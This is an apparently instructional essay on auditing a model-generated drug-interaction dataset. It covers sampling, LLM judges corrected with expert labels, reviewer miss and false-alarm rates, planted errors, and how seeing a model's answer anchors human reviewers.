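Sampling is unnecessary if a full check is affordable. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025) had five researchers with PhD-level training review about 11,000 model-written science questions for *SciCUEval*. The reviewers received 30 dollars per 100 questions, 3,300 dollars in all, and finished in a week. They accepted a question only if it tested the intended skill, was clearly worded, and had a correct answer that the accompanying material supported. The paper reports that 90.83 percent met all three criteria. That would be about 10,000 questions, but the released dataset has 11,343.

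A full check has no sampling error, and it also identifies the individual records to remove.

SciCUEval was cheap to check because each question took little time. If the five reviewers each worked 40 hours, they spent about a minute per question. At five minutes per record and 60 dollars an hour, a full check of the drug data would cost about 100,000 dollars, or five dollars per record. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a bad record costs the company. If the average is 200 dollars, a full check pays for itself when more than 2.5 percent of the records are wrong (5/200). A sample can show whether the dataset's error rate is probably above or below 2.5 percent.

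### Correcting an automatic judge with expert labels

A language model can judge all 20,000 records for much less than the pharmacists would charge, but its verdicts may be wrong. Experts rejected about 9 percent of the SciCUEval questions they saw, all of which GPT-4o had already approved. Prediction-powered inference uses expert labels on a random subset to correct the model's overall result.

Let f be 1 if the judge flags a record and 0 if it does not, and let y be 1 if the expert finds the record wrong and 0 if not. If the judge covers all N records and experts check a random n of them, then

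estimated error rate = (sum of f over all N records) / N + (sum of (y − f) over the n checked records) / n.

The first part is the judge's error rate, and the second is the average amount by which the judge was off. The correction works even for a poor judge, because the random subset is used to measure how large its mistakes are. Lin and colleagues use the same kind of correction for their predictions.

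Suppose the judge flags 800 of the 20,000 records, or 4 percent, and the pharmacists check a random 400. They find 20 errors, four of which the judge missed, and one correct record that the judge wrongly flagged. The correction is therefore (4 − 1)/400, or 0.75 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 4.75 percent, with a margin of about 1.1 points at 95 percent confidence. The pharmacists' labels alone would give 5 percent with a margin of 2.1 points, and the pharmacists would have to check nearly four times as many records to match the combined estimate's margin.

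A weak judge can make the estimate less precise. If the judge had missed four errors and raised 12 false alarms, it would have disagreed with the pharmacists on 16 of 400 records, or 4 percent. With an error rate of 3 percent in the records, the pharmacists' labels alone would then have given a more precise estimate. As a rough guide, the judge helps only if its rate of disagreement with the experts is lower than the error rate in the records.

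The method also has the same flaw as the textbook margin of error. Suppose the judge flags 2 percent of the dataset, and the pharmacists check 100 records and agree with it on every one. Every difference y − f is zero, so the correction and its margin are zero too, and the company would report an error rate of exactly 2 percent. But 100 agreements are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 2.95 percent, by the same exact bound as for 100 clean records. All of those disagreements could be errors that the judge missed, so the company can only say that the error rate is probably below about 5 percent.

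## Errors that reviewers miss

The bounds and acceptance rules given so far hold only if the pharmacists reject every faulty record they see. Real reviewers pass some faulty records and reject some good ones, and both mistakes affect how to interpret the number of records they reject.

### From the reported error rate to the true one

Reviewer sensitivity, Se, is the probability that a reviewer flags a record that contains an error. Reviewer specificity, Sp, is the probability that a reviewer passes a record that contains none, so 1 − Sp is the false-alarm rate. If a share p of the records is faulty, reviewers rightly flag p × Se of all records and wrongly flag (1 − p)(1 − Sp). On average they therefore report

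apparent error rate = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp).

Solving for p gives the corrected estimate:

p = (apparent error rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose 5 percent of the drug records are faulty, and the pharmacists catch 44 percent of those but also flag 10 percent of the good ones. They will flag 2.2 + 9.5 = 11.7 percent of the records, more than twice the true error rate, even though they miss over half of the errors. The formula corrects this to (0.117 − 0.10) / 0.34 = 5 percent. Misses and false alarms cancel out when about 15 percent of the records are faulty, so these reviewers overestimate the error rate below that level and underestimate it above.

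The correction is less useful than it looks because dividing by 0.34 also triples the sampling error. In a sample of 100, the corrected estimate of 5 percent would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If the pharmacists flagged only eight records, the estimate would be negative. A better approach is to have a third person recheck the dozen or so flagged records, which takes an hour and removes most false alarms. Missed errors are harder to deal with because nobody knows which records they are in.

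### Correcting the bound for a clean sample

A clean sample contains no flags, so the bound of 2.95 percent for 100 records is really a bound on the apparent error rate. The apparent rate is at least p × Se, whatever the specificity, so

upper bound on the error rate = upper bound on the apparent rate / Se.

If the pharmacists catch 44 percent of faulty records, the upper bound on the share of faulty records rises from 2.95 to about 6.7 percent, or 1,340 of the 20,000 records. If they would pass any record, faulty or not, their sensitivity is zero and the clean sample gives no bound.

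The pharmacists almost certainly didn't have a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, because reviewers with that rate would pass 100 good records in a row only about once in 38,000 tries. But a low false-alarm rate may also mean that they missed more errors, since people who rarely raise a false alarm often need a lot of evidence before they object to anything.

Missed errors also weaken the acceptance rules. The plan that allows three errors in 132 records is meant to give a dataset with 5 percent errors only a 10 percent chance of passing. If reviewers catch 44 percent of errors and raise no false alarms, that chance rises to 67 percent. Lowering it to 10 percent again would take a sample of about 300 records. Even if reviewers checked every record, they would miss 560 of every 1,000 faulty ones.

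### How many errors experts catch

The figures of 44 and 10 percent come from *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), which describes an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

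The experts disagreed with the altered scores 44 percent of the time, and with scores that were about right 10 percent of the time. They caught 29 percent of the errors when the score was off by two points, 41 percent at three points and 55 percent at four. So sensitivity depends on the size of the errors as well as on the reviewers. If the pharmacists' sensitivity were 29 percent, the bound for their clean sample would be about 10 percent, and at 55 percent it would be 5.4 percent.

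These figures do not apply directly to pharmacists. Teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the experts agreed only moderately with each other before they saw the AI's scores. A pharmacist who compares a severity grade with a reference work answers a much easier question. The test also covered only 26 altered scores.

An experiment with medical text gave even lower catch rates. The PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study in which 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages using AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and at least 13 of the physicians missed each one. Epocrates, a medical reference service, puts the number at 13 to 15 and adds that 75 percent of the participants considered the drafts safe. Only a quarter to a third of the physicians therefore caught each error, which would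 put the bound for 100 clean records somewhere between 8 and 12 percent. But four errors are a very small sample, and the physicians were answering patients rather than auditing the drafts.

Reviewers can do much better. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a result in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Errors were so common in those drafts that the reviewers had good reason to expect them.

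Missed errors may also explain why TACRED's creators found only 6.7 percent of labels wrong, while the team that later checked every record found 23.9 percent. If missed errors explain the whole gap, the creators caught only about 28 percent (6.7 / 23.9) of the errors in the labels they reviewed.

### When reviewers reject correct data

An audit can also make good data look bad. For *M4FC*, Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract labels from fact-checking articles about images, such as where someone took a photo and whether a claim about it was true. For a sample of articles, two crowd workers compared each label with the text. The researchers had already excluded 33 of the 79 workers for failing attention checks.

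Both workers approved 75.8 percent of the labels as correct, and at least one worker approved 96.6 percent. The researchers then checked the whole test set themselves and found only 0.7 percent of the labels wrong or partly wrong.

The two percentages imply that a typical worker rejected about 14 percent of the labels. If fewer than 1 percent were wrong, almost all of those rejections were false alarms, and the workers' specificity was about 87 percent. In one case, a false caption described a photo of a protest in Dhaka as a protest in Kerala. Both workers rejected a correct label for the event in the caption, and Geng and colleagues suspect that they confused it with the event in the photo.

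The researchers' figure may be a little low, because they were checking their own dataset and could see the labels. The test set also contained only the most recent articles. But the workers' stricter figure could be right only if the researchers missed more than 30 wrong labels for every one they found.

The rule for combining two reviewers matters a great deal here. Suppose each catches 44 percent of errors, wrongly flags 10 percent of good records, and makes mistakes independently of the other:

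| Rule | Errors caught | Good records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 44 percent | 10 percent |
| Two reviewers, either can reject | 69 percent | 19 percent |
| Two reviewers, both must reject | 19 percent | 1 percent |

For the drug records, it makes sense to let either pharmacist reject a record and then have someone recheck the rejections. The gain will probably be smaller than in the table, because people tend to miss the same errors. One of the EduPanel videos placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI system detected the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

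### Why rare errors may be easier to miss

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, recount the original laboratory result, in which people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. They write that the likely causes are that people give up searching sooner and become less willing to say they have found something.

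The best summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. It combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which 1 to 30 percent of the images contained a target and one in which about half did. The researchers measured separately how well people could tell targets from other things and how much evidence they needed before reporting one. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets apart did not change reliably. (Psychologists call that ability "sensitivity", but reviewer sensitivity, as defined here, falls whenever people become more reluctant to report an error.)

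The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can be a sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues also could not get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, did not find that experts miss rare targets more often. Ten radiologists looked for three kinds of lesion in lung scans, each shown for at most one second. They missed 1.5 percent of the cancers, which appeared in 2 percent of the scans, and 4.3 percent of the bullae (usually harmless air pockets), which appeared in 40 percent. The researchers attribute this partly to the radiologists' knowledge of which lesions are serious. However, the lesions were easy to see, and half of the scans contained one. The radiologists never went through a long series of scans with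 nothing to report, as a pharmacist reviewing a good dataset would.

All of this evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for letters, weapons or tumours in an image, so applying it to experts who read text is an inference. A pharmacist who has just passed 80 records will plausibly read the next one less carefully, but a checklist that requires written evidence for every answer makes it harder to stop reading early.

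The shift was larger in studies that told people after every image whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, the shift goes the other way, and people include more borderline cases in a category as its members become rarer. The pharmacists classify records without feedback, so if the dataset has very few errors, they might start rejecting records over trivial faults. The company can't assume that either effect applies, so it should measure how well its own reviewers do.

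### Measuring sensitivity with planted errors

The most direct measurement is to hide known errors among the real records and count how many the reviewers catch. For the drug data, the company could do this in six steps:

1. Collect errors that the model has really made, from earlier drafts, pilot reviews or user complaints. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) takes a similar approach, drawing its categories of error from published corrections.
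2. Introduce one such error into each of, say, 20 records that are known to be correct. An expert who is not taking part in the audit should confirm that each altered record is now wrong. Dong and colleagues had to discard eight of their 34 altered scores because they did not meet conditions of this kind.
3. Fix the number and types of planted errors before the review, and give the list to someone other than the reviewers.
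4. Mix the altered records into the sample at random, in the same format as the others. The pharmacists may know that the batch contains planted errors, but not how many or where.
5. Count an error as caught only if a pharmacist flags the altered field. Rejecting the record for some other reason doesn't count.
6. Publish the number caught and the number planted, with an interval, and keep the altered records out of both the pass rate and the released dataset.

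The interval matters because 20 planted errors are a small sample too. Even if the pharmacists catch all 20, their sensitivity could be as low as 86 percent, since reviewers with that sensitivity would still catch all 20 about 5 percent of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The table shows what three possible results would mean for a clean sample of 100 real records.

| Planted errors caught | Catch rate | Lowest plausible sensitivity | Bound using the catch rate | Bound using the lowest plausible sensitivity |
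|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100 percent | 86 percent | 2.95 percent | 3.4 percent |
| 15 of 20 | 75 percent | 54 percent | 3.9 percent | 5.4 percent |
| 9 of 20 | 45 percent | 26 percent | 6.6 percent | 11.4 percent |

The last column combines two limits that each have a 5 percent risk of being wrong, so the overall confidence could be as low as 90 percent. To guarantee 95 percent overall, the company can calculate each limit at 97.5 percent confidence, which raises the first bound in that column from 3.4 to 4.4 percent. To show that sensitivity is at least 95 percent, reviewers would have to catch all of 59 planted errors, which would take about five more hours of reviewing.

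The catch rate applies only to the batch that contained the planted errors. With 20 of them among 120 records, at least a sixth of the batch is faulty. If the low-prevalence effect carries over to text, the pharmacists will catch a larger share of the errors in this batch than in an earlier one with hardly any. The company therefore can't use a later test to vouch for its original 100 records.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

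A high catch rate on planted errors means little if they were easier to spot than the real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a test for AI systems that review scientific papers, in which an LLM inserted contradictions into the text. People rated 50 of the contradictions and found that 34 percent did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences and 8 percent sounded obviously AI-written. A reviewer could notice such a passage without knowing anything about the subject.

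For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) replaced a first set of planted errors because AI reviewers found them too easily. The final set had 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Eleven AI systems together caught 93, and the seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. Litvak does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, or how common each type is.

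People also catch some types of error more often than others. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted medication hazards, 63 percent of health workers noticed an expired drug, and 55 percent noticed a wrong drug or a documented allergy. Physicians were more likely to spot the allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates. *For the record* warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find in clinical notes, because a reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

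The company should therefore plant several types of error and weight each catch rate by how common that type is among real errors:

overall sensitivity = Σ (share of real errors of type k) × (catch rate for type k).

Suppose the pharmacists catch 90 percent of wrong severity grades but only 40 percent of missing actions. If the company plants equal numbers of each, they will catch 65 percent of the planted errors. But if 80 percent of the model's real errors are missing actions, the pharmacists will catch only 50 percent of those real errors, and the upper bound on the error rate for their clean sample is 5.9 percent instead of 4.5 percent.

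The share of each error type has to come from an earlier audit, which may have missed the subtler types. A slower second check of some real records, perhaps with an hour for each, would help because it tests the pharmacists on real errors rather than invented ones.

### Whether planting makes reviewers more vigilant

Airports train and monitor baggage screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screeners that the threat was fake. Planted errors might keep data reviewers alert in the same way.

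Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea by having students search for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 displays with a known target to 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays, without increasing false alarms. In a later version with two possible targets, T and O, the detection rate rose from 68.7 to 74.4 percent.

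The benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target the researchers had planted. When every planted target was a T, the students got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the planted targets drew attention to similar shapes. If the same applies to text, a company that plants only wrong severity grades could end up with pharmacists who are good at finding those but no better at finding missing advice, which would make its measured catch rate especially misleading.

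Feedback on the planted targets was not essential, but the students who received it did better. A company that wants to measure sensitivity should still wait until the end of the batch to give feedback, because immediate feedback would show the pharmacists what kinds of errors to look for.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reported a more discouraging result from comparing planted targets with double reading. In double reading, two people examine every image and a third settles disagreements. With planted targets, one person examined each real image and the time saved went to extra images with a known target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent. In the experiment with simulated tumours, people found more targets with this method, but their false alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20 percent. There was no convincing evidence that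 they had become better at telling tumours from harmless spots, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Most participants were undergraduates, and the images were artificial.

More false alarms are a serious problem in cancer screening, where each one can frighten a patient and lead to further tests. In a data audit, a false alarm takes a few minutes to recheck, so accepting more of them could be worthwhile. But the experiment doesn't support replacing the second pharmacist with planted errors.

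Reminding reviewers why their work matters might also help. In one experiment by Kunar and colleagues, people without medical training missed fewer cancers in mammograms after the researchers stressed the medical importance of the task. Signing a pledge to do their best made no difference with mammograms, though it did help in a letter search. Falsely telling people that they were missing about 40 percent of the cancers reduced misses but caused more false alarms. The company can explain to its pharmacists what a wrong severity grade could do to a patient, which takes little effort and no deception.

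## Reviewing the model's answer or annotating without seeing it

The pharmacists may also have missed errors because the model had already filled in all 20 fields. They only had to decide whether its answers looked right, rather than work out the answers themselves. Survey researchers call this kind of check dependent verification. The term comes from coding written survey answers, where one coder turns a reply such as "I drive a delivery van" into an occupation code, and a second person sees the code and approves or corrects it.

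In blind annotation, the expert produces an answer without seeing the model's, and someone then compares the two. For the severity field, a pharmacist doing blind annotation sees the names of the two drugs and an empty field, while one doing dependent verification sees the word "moderate" and decides whether it is right.

Most of the experiments suggest that experts approve wrong answers considerably more often than they would have given them unprompted, so the choice between the two methods probably affects the number of errors as well as the cost.

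### Why reviewers approve wrong answers

People's judgments tend to stay close to a value they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A pharmacist who would have graded a drug interaction as severe may accept the model's "moderate" because it is already on the screen and seems defensible.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, adapt four more general explanations from research on survey coding:

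- People try to save mental effort, and approving an answer usually takes less effort than finding one.
- They rely on rules of thumb, such as trusting a source whose first few answers were right.
- Liking or trusting a source can override their own reasoning.
- They expect a system to behave logically, so they do not look for random mistakes.

All four could apply to the pharmacists. An LLM writes fluently and gets most records right, and approval takes one click on many review screens.

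### Editing a parser's output

A parser is a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on each other. Before LLMs, developers often built test data for parsers by having people correct a parser's output. A 1993 study supported this practice, finding that correcting a program's part-of-speech labels was faster than labeling from scratch and gave better and more consistent results.

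Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. Five students with seven months of training and practice worked on 360 sentences written by learners of English. The students' roles were assigned at random for each sentence. One annotated it from scratch, another reviewed that annotation, and two more each reviewed the output of a different parser, either Turbo or RBG. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the annotation.

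This gave three finished versions of every sentence, and the researchers scored both parsers against each version. Each score is the percentage of words that a parser linked to the right word with the right label.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation, reviewed | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output, reviewed | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output, reviewed | 84.4 | 87.9 |

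Turbo's apparent error rate was 17.7 percent against the human answer key and 10.8 percent against the key made from its own output. Each parser also scored higher against the other parser's key than against the human one, probably because the two parsers produce some of the same analyses.

The reviewers could have been right to accept more of the parsers' choices, since grammatical analysis allows some disagreement. To test this, the fifth student compared the versions without knowing their source, and preferred the human version in 57 to 64 percent of the cases where it differed from a parser-based one. So the edited versions were somewhat worse, although many of the differences were hard to judge.

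### Labels suggested by a language model

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a similar test with LLMs and 410 crowdworkers. They mainly used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination. Five people read each excerpt and chose from 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it.

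Some participants worked without help. Others saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text with a note that they came from an AI, or already highlighted in the form. The majority chose 40 percent of GPT-4's labels when participants worked without help and 81 to 87 percent when they could see the suggestions.

The researchers then measured GPT-4's performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those from people who had seen the suggestions as plain text. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 and 0.79 against the same two sets of labels.

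Highlighting GPT-4's suggested labels had the strongest effect on unanimity. The share of these labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8 percent when they worked without suggestions to 38 percent when the form had already highlighted them. Suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the data. Without them, annotators labeled only four excerpts as mentioning a vaccination decision based on data, compared with 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text.

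The suggestions did not save time. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, though those with suggestions also had to rate them. People who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers.

These labels are subjective, so the majority label chosen without suggestions was not necessarily right, and some people may have accepted a suggestion because it showed them something they had overlooked. But a score of 0.79 is a poor measure of GPT-4's accuracy, because GPT-4's suggestions had influenced the labels it was scored against. The participants were not experts, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be less influenced by the suggestions.

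### When an objection takes more work

Beck and colleagues used a task with objectively right answers. Their 2,784 online participants looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that the researchers had chosen but presented as extracted by an AI, and the participants had to decide whether it was correct. Each person saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted, and four of those had wrong figures.

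Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They accepted more wrong figures than the other half did but rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was no lower (68 percent, against 66). Neither result is impressive, since rejecting every figure would have scored 57 percent.

Fewer false alarms can make up for more missed errors when the goal is to produce labels, but usually not in an audit, because a false alarm is much easier to correct than a missed error. The pharmacists' form should therefore require the same work to approve a record as to reject it, for example by having them enter the grade from the reference work for every record.

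How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They corrected 82 percent of mistyped or invented figures and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They corrected only 31 percent when they had to apply the rules from the tutorial to recognise the error. In the drug records, a wrong dose would be comparable to a mistyped or invented figure, while a misapplied severity definition would be an error that people need the rules to recognise.

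Accuracy also varied with trust in AI. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those with less favourable views were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. Participants who had not taken the survey performed about as well as the more AI-friendly half of those who had. The people who built the pipeline presumably trust it, so it is a bad idea for them to do the audit.

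Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10 percent of participants made no clear difference to how well they did, and neither did whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. Everyone worked with the suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many errors people missed because of them.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Pharmacists know much more about drugs than crowdworkers know about emissions reporting, so experiments with experts are more relevant to the running case. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and place each in a category of BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

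| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced correctly read fewer than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. If the pharmacists caught errors at that rate, the upper bound on errors for their clean sample would be 6.5 percent instead of 2.95 percent.

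The table compares different images, so part of the gap could come from some being harder than others. A pilot study from July 2026 avoided this problem. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten mammography readers worked first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The analysis covered 60 cases. Where the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without the tool to 39 percent with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images less intently.

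When the tool had wrongly marked a healthy area, the readers' specificity rose from 21 percent without it to 39 percent with it. So they could dismiss a visible mistake but searched less carefully where the tool had marked nothing. The test was small and contained far more AI errors than normal practice would.

In the drug data, a missing action in the advice field is like an unmarked cancer, because nothing on the screen prompts the pharmacist to look for it. Dependent verification may therefore be especially bad at finding omissions.

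Dratsch has proposed remedies such as showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA, the North American society of radiologists. Showing probabilities could backfire with LLMs, which are often very confident in wrong answers.

### Specialists who audit an argument

The best evidence in favour of showing experts a model's work comes from *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). It studied long research reports written by AI agents, in which a single claim can take hours to check. The study recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, and had each check reports that answered their own research questions.

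The researchers hid 143 test claims with known answers among the real claims. Of these, 120 contained planted errors, such as a reversed cause and effect or a finding that went beyond its evidence. The other 23 were narrow claims that the cited source supported. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

In the first round, the specialists worked without AI help and judged 60.8 percent of the test claims correctly. In three further rounds, they saw the verdict and reasoning of an AI agent that had checked the same claims, with a stronger agent each time. They did not know how good the agents were. The researchers had warned them that both the agents' answers and their own earlier ones contained mistakes, and had told them to change an answer only if the agent had better evidence. Their accuracy rose to 80.4 percent, then 85.3 and then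 90.9 percent.

The paper breaks down the changes by who was right at first. Its percentages match the first audit and correspond to these numbers of claims:

| Specialist's first answer | Agent's answer | Claims | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The agent misled the specialists on four claims, or 2.8 percent of the total. That figure understates the risk, because the agent could only mislead specialists who would otherwise have been right. There were 23 cases where this could happen, and the agent misled them in 17 percent of those. The specialists still gained 32 correct answers with the agent and lost only four. Together they did better than either did alone, and the agent's accuracy alone was about 73 percent.

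This was a much more favourable setting than the pharmacists'. The specialists had already committed to an answer, and the agent had to give evidence that they could check. No comparison group rechecked the claims without an agent, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at them again. An unusually high 84 percent of the claims in the test set were planted errors, so anyone who became more suspicious would have scored higher.

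The last row of the table shows a limit of any comparison between an expert and a model. The specialist and the agent gave the same verdict on 80 claims, and both were wrong on 16 of them. A team that investigated only the disagreements would have missed all 16 errors.

The experiment also gives reason to doubt that an expert working alone produces a perfect answer key. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are more reliable when they audit an argument than when they label difficult claims from scratch.

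### A small test of the cost

Blind annotation may also add too little to justify the extra time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had an LLM label Polish texts with 24 emotions and other qualities, such as "joyful" or "ironic". Two annotators first reviewed the model's labels for 40 texts. They agreed with each other, and with the model, 70 to 80 percent of the time. When they then labelled texts without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50 percent longer. The researchers therefore had them review the model's labels for the remaining 160 texts.

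That was a sensible decision for a small project, but the test is weak evidence that anchoring is harmless. It involved two people, and the paper gives no figure for the drop in agreement. If they saw the same 40 texts both times, they may have remembered some of the model's labels. Measuring agreement also does not show which labels were correct.

### Accurate labels and evidence about the model

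These results conflict less than they seem to because the experiments measured different things. Huang and colleagues asked whether experts give better answers after seeing a model's work, but an auditor needs to know how often the model is wrong. Seeing the model's answer can improve a reviewer's final labels and still make the reviewer's approval useless as evidence of the model's accuracy.

Suppose the model has graded the severity of 1,000 interactions and got 50 of them wrong. A pharmacist working alone would get 10 percent wrong, independently of the model. If the pharmacist approved everything, 950 of the final grades would be right, compared with 900 if the pharmacist had worked alone. But the approvals would contain no information about the model, and the company would report an error rate of zero.

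Blind annotation would reveal 45 of the model's 50 errors, because the pharmacist would grade those records correctly. It would also produce 95 disagreements in which the model was right and the pharmacist wrong. If the company counted all 140 disagreements as model errors, it would report an error rate of 14 percent, almost three times the true rate of 5 percent. Someone therefore has to settle each disagreement, ideally a third pharmacist who sees both grades in random order without knowing which is the model's.

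If dependent verification caught 44 percent of errors, as in the test with teaching videos, the company would find only 22 of the 50. Blind annotation would find about twice as many, but it would take more work and produce 95 additional disagreements to settle.

### Choosing the answer key

To settle a disagreement, a company also needs a trustworthy answer key. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much can depend on it. In the experiment, 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately mediocre AI classifier, in two sessions 28 days apart.

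The classifier's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 percent when the researchers scored their answers against the labels from the public database that supplied the X-rays. The researchers also had a radiologist and two radiology residents grade the images independently, and this panel considered 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, and in the main analysis that gain could have been due to chance.

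Most of the apparent benefit had come from the 23 ambiguous images. The classifier had been trained on other images in the same database, so when it influenced students' answers on these images, it tended to move them towards the database's label, which the scoring counted as an improvement. The panel's verdicts are not necessarily closer to the truth, since its members often disagreed. Trained radiologists might also have reacted to the classifier differently from teenagers.

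The same could happen with the drug data. If the model learned its severity grades from one reference work and the company uses that work as the answer key, agreeing with the model will look like accuracy even where other references give a different grade. For doubtful interactions, the third pharmacist should be able to record that the references conflict.

### Answering first and then seeing the model's answer

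In one practical design, experts commit to an answer before they see the model's. The company gets a blind answer for every sampled record, and the experts can then learn from the model's answer and correct any oversight in their own.

Baltay and colleagues used this design in the session with the classifier. The students entered a diagnosis, then saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. For the 27 clear images, 61 answers changed from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, by the panel's standard. Students who had answered first still switched to wrong answers after seeing the classifier's, but the software kept both answers, so the researchers could count how often this happened.

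*User eXperience Perception Insights Dataset (UXPID)* (Kulyabin, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published match to the drug records. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to summarise 7,130 discussions from a forum about industrial automation products, with fields such as problem severity and user mood. Three experts assessed 20 fields for each of 32 discussions before looking at the model's answers. Of the 640 answers, 73 percent matched the experts' exactly, 14 percent differed in minor ways and 13 percent clearly disagreed.

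Kulyabin and colleagues combine the first two groups into an "adequate-agreement rate" of 87 percent. The remaining 13 percent are about 83 clear disagreements, or more than two per discussion, so most of the discussions could have failed under a veto rule. The disagreements were concentrated in fields that required some interpretation, such as whether the user's problem had been solved, and some may not have been the model's mistakes.

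The percentages do not estimate the quality of all 7,130 discussions, because the team picked the 32 by hand to cover a range of topics. The team also revised its instructions to the model after each of three rounds and tested them on the same 32 discussions, which probably made agreement higher than it would be on new ones.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) used a cheaper version at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators judged what short texts reveal about the speaker, for example whether the person is a parent or a vegetarian. They gave their own answers before anyone considered the model's, partly because of the results of Schroeder and colleagues. A senior expert then reviewed selected cases in which the model disagreed and kept the annotator's answer unless there was clear evidence against it. The expert also audited some texts at random, which could reveal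 errors that the annotator and the model shared.

For the drug data, the software should lock the pharmacist's first answer, then show the model's answer and save any change separately. A third pharmacist should settle disagreements between the first answers and the model's, and the company should use the results to calculate the error rate. If it used only the final answers, it would miss errors where a pharmacist first answered correctly but then switched to the model's wrong answer.

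### Blind annotation of a random subset

Filling in all 100 sampled records without the model's answers would take about 33 hours at a minute per field. The company could instead have one pharmacist review all 100 with the model's answers in view, and the other fill in a random 30 without seeing the answers, which would take ten hours.

Suppose the first pharmacist passes all 100 records, but the second one's work reveals three errors among the 30. The estimated error rate is then 10 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 24 percent (5 percent in each tail). Even the lower end of that interval is about as high as the 2.95 percent upper bound that the clean sample seemed to support. The company would also know which errors the first pharmacist had overlooked.

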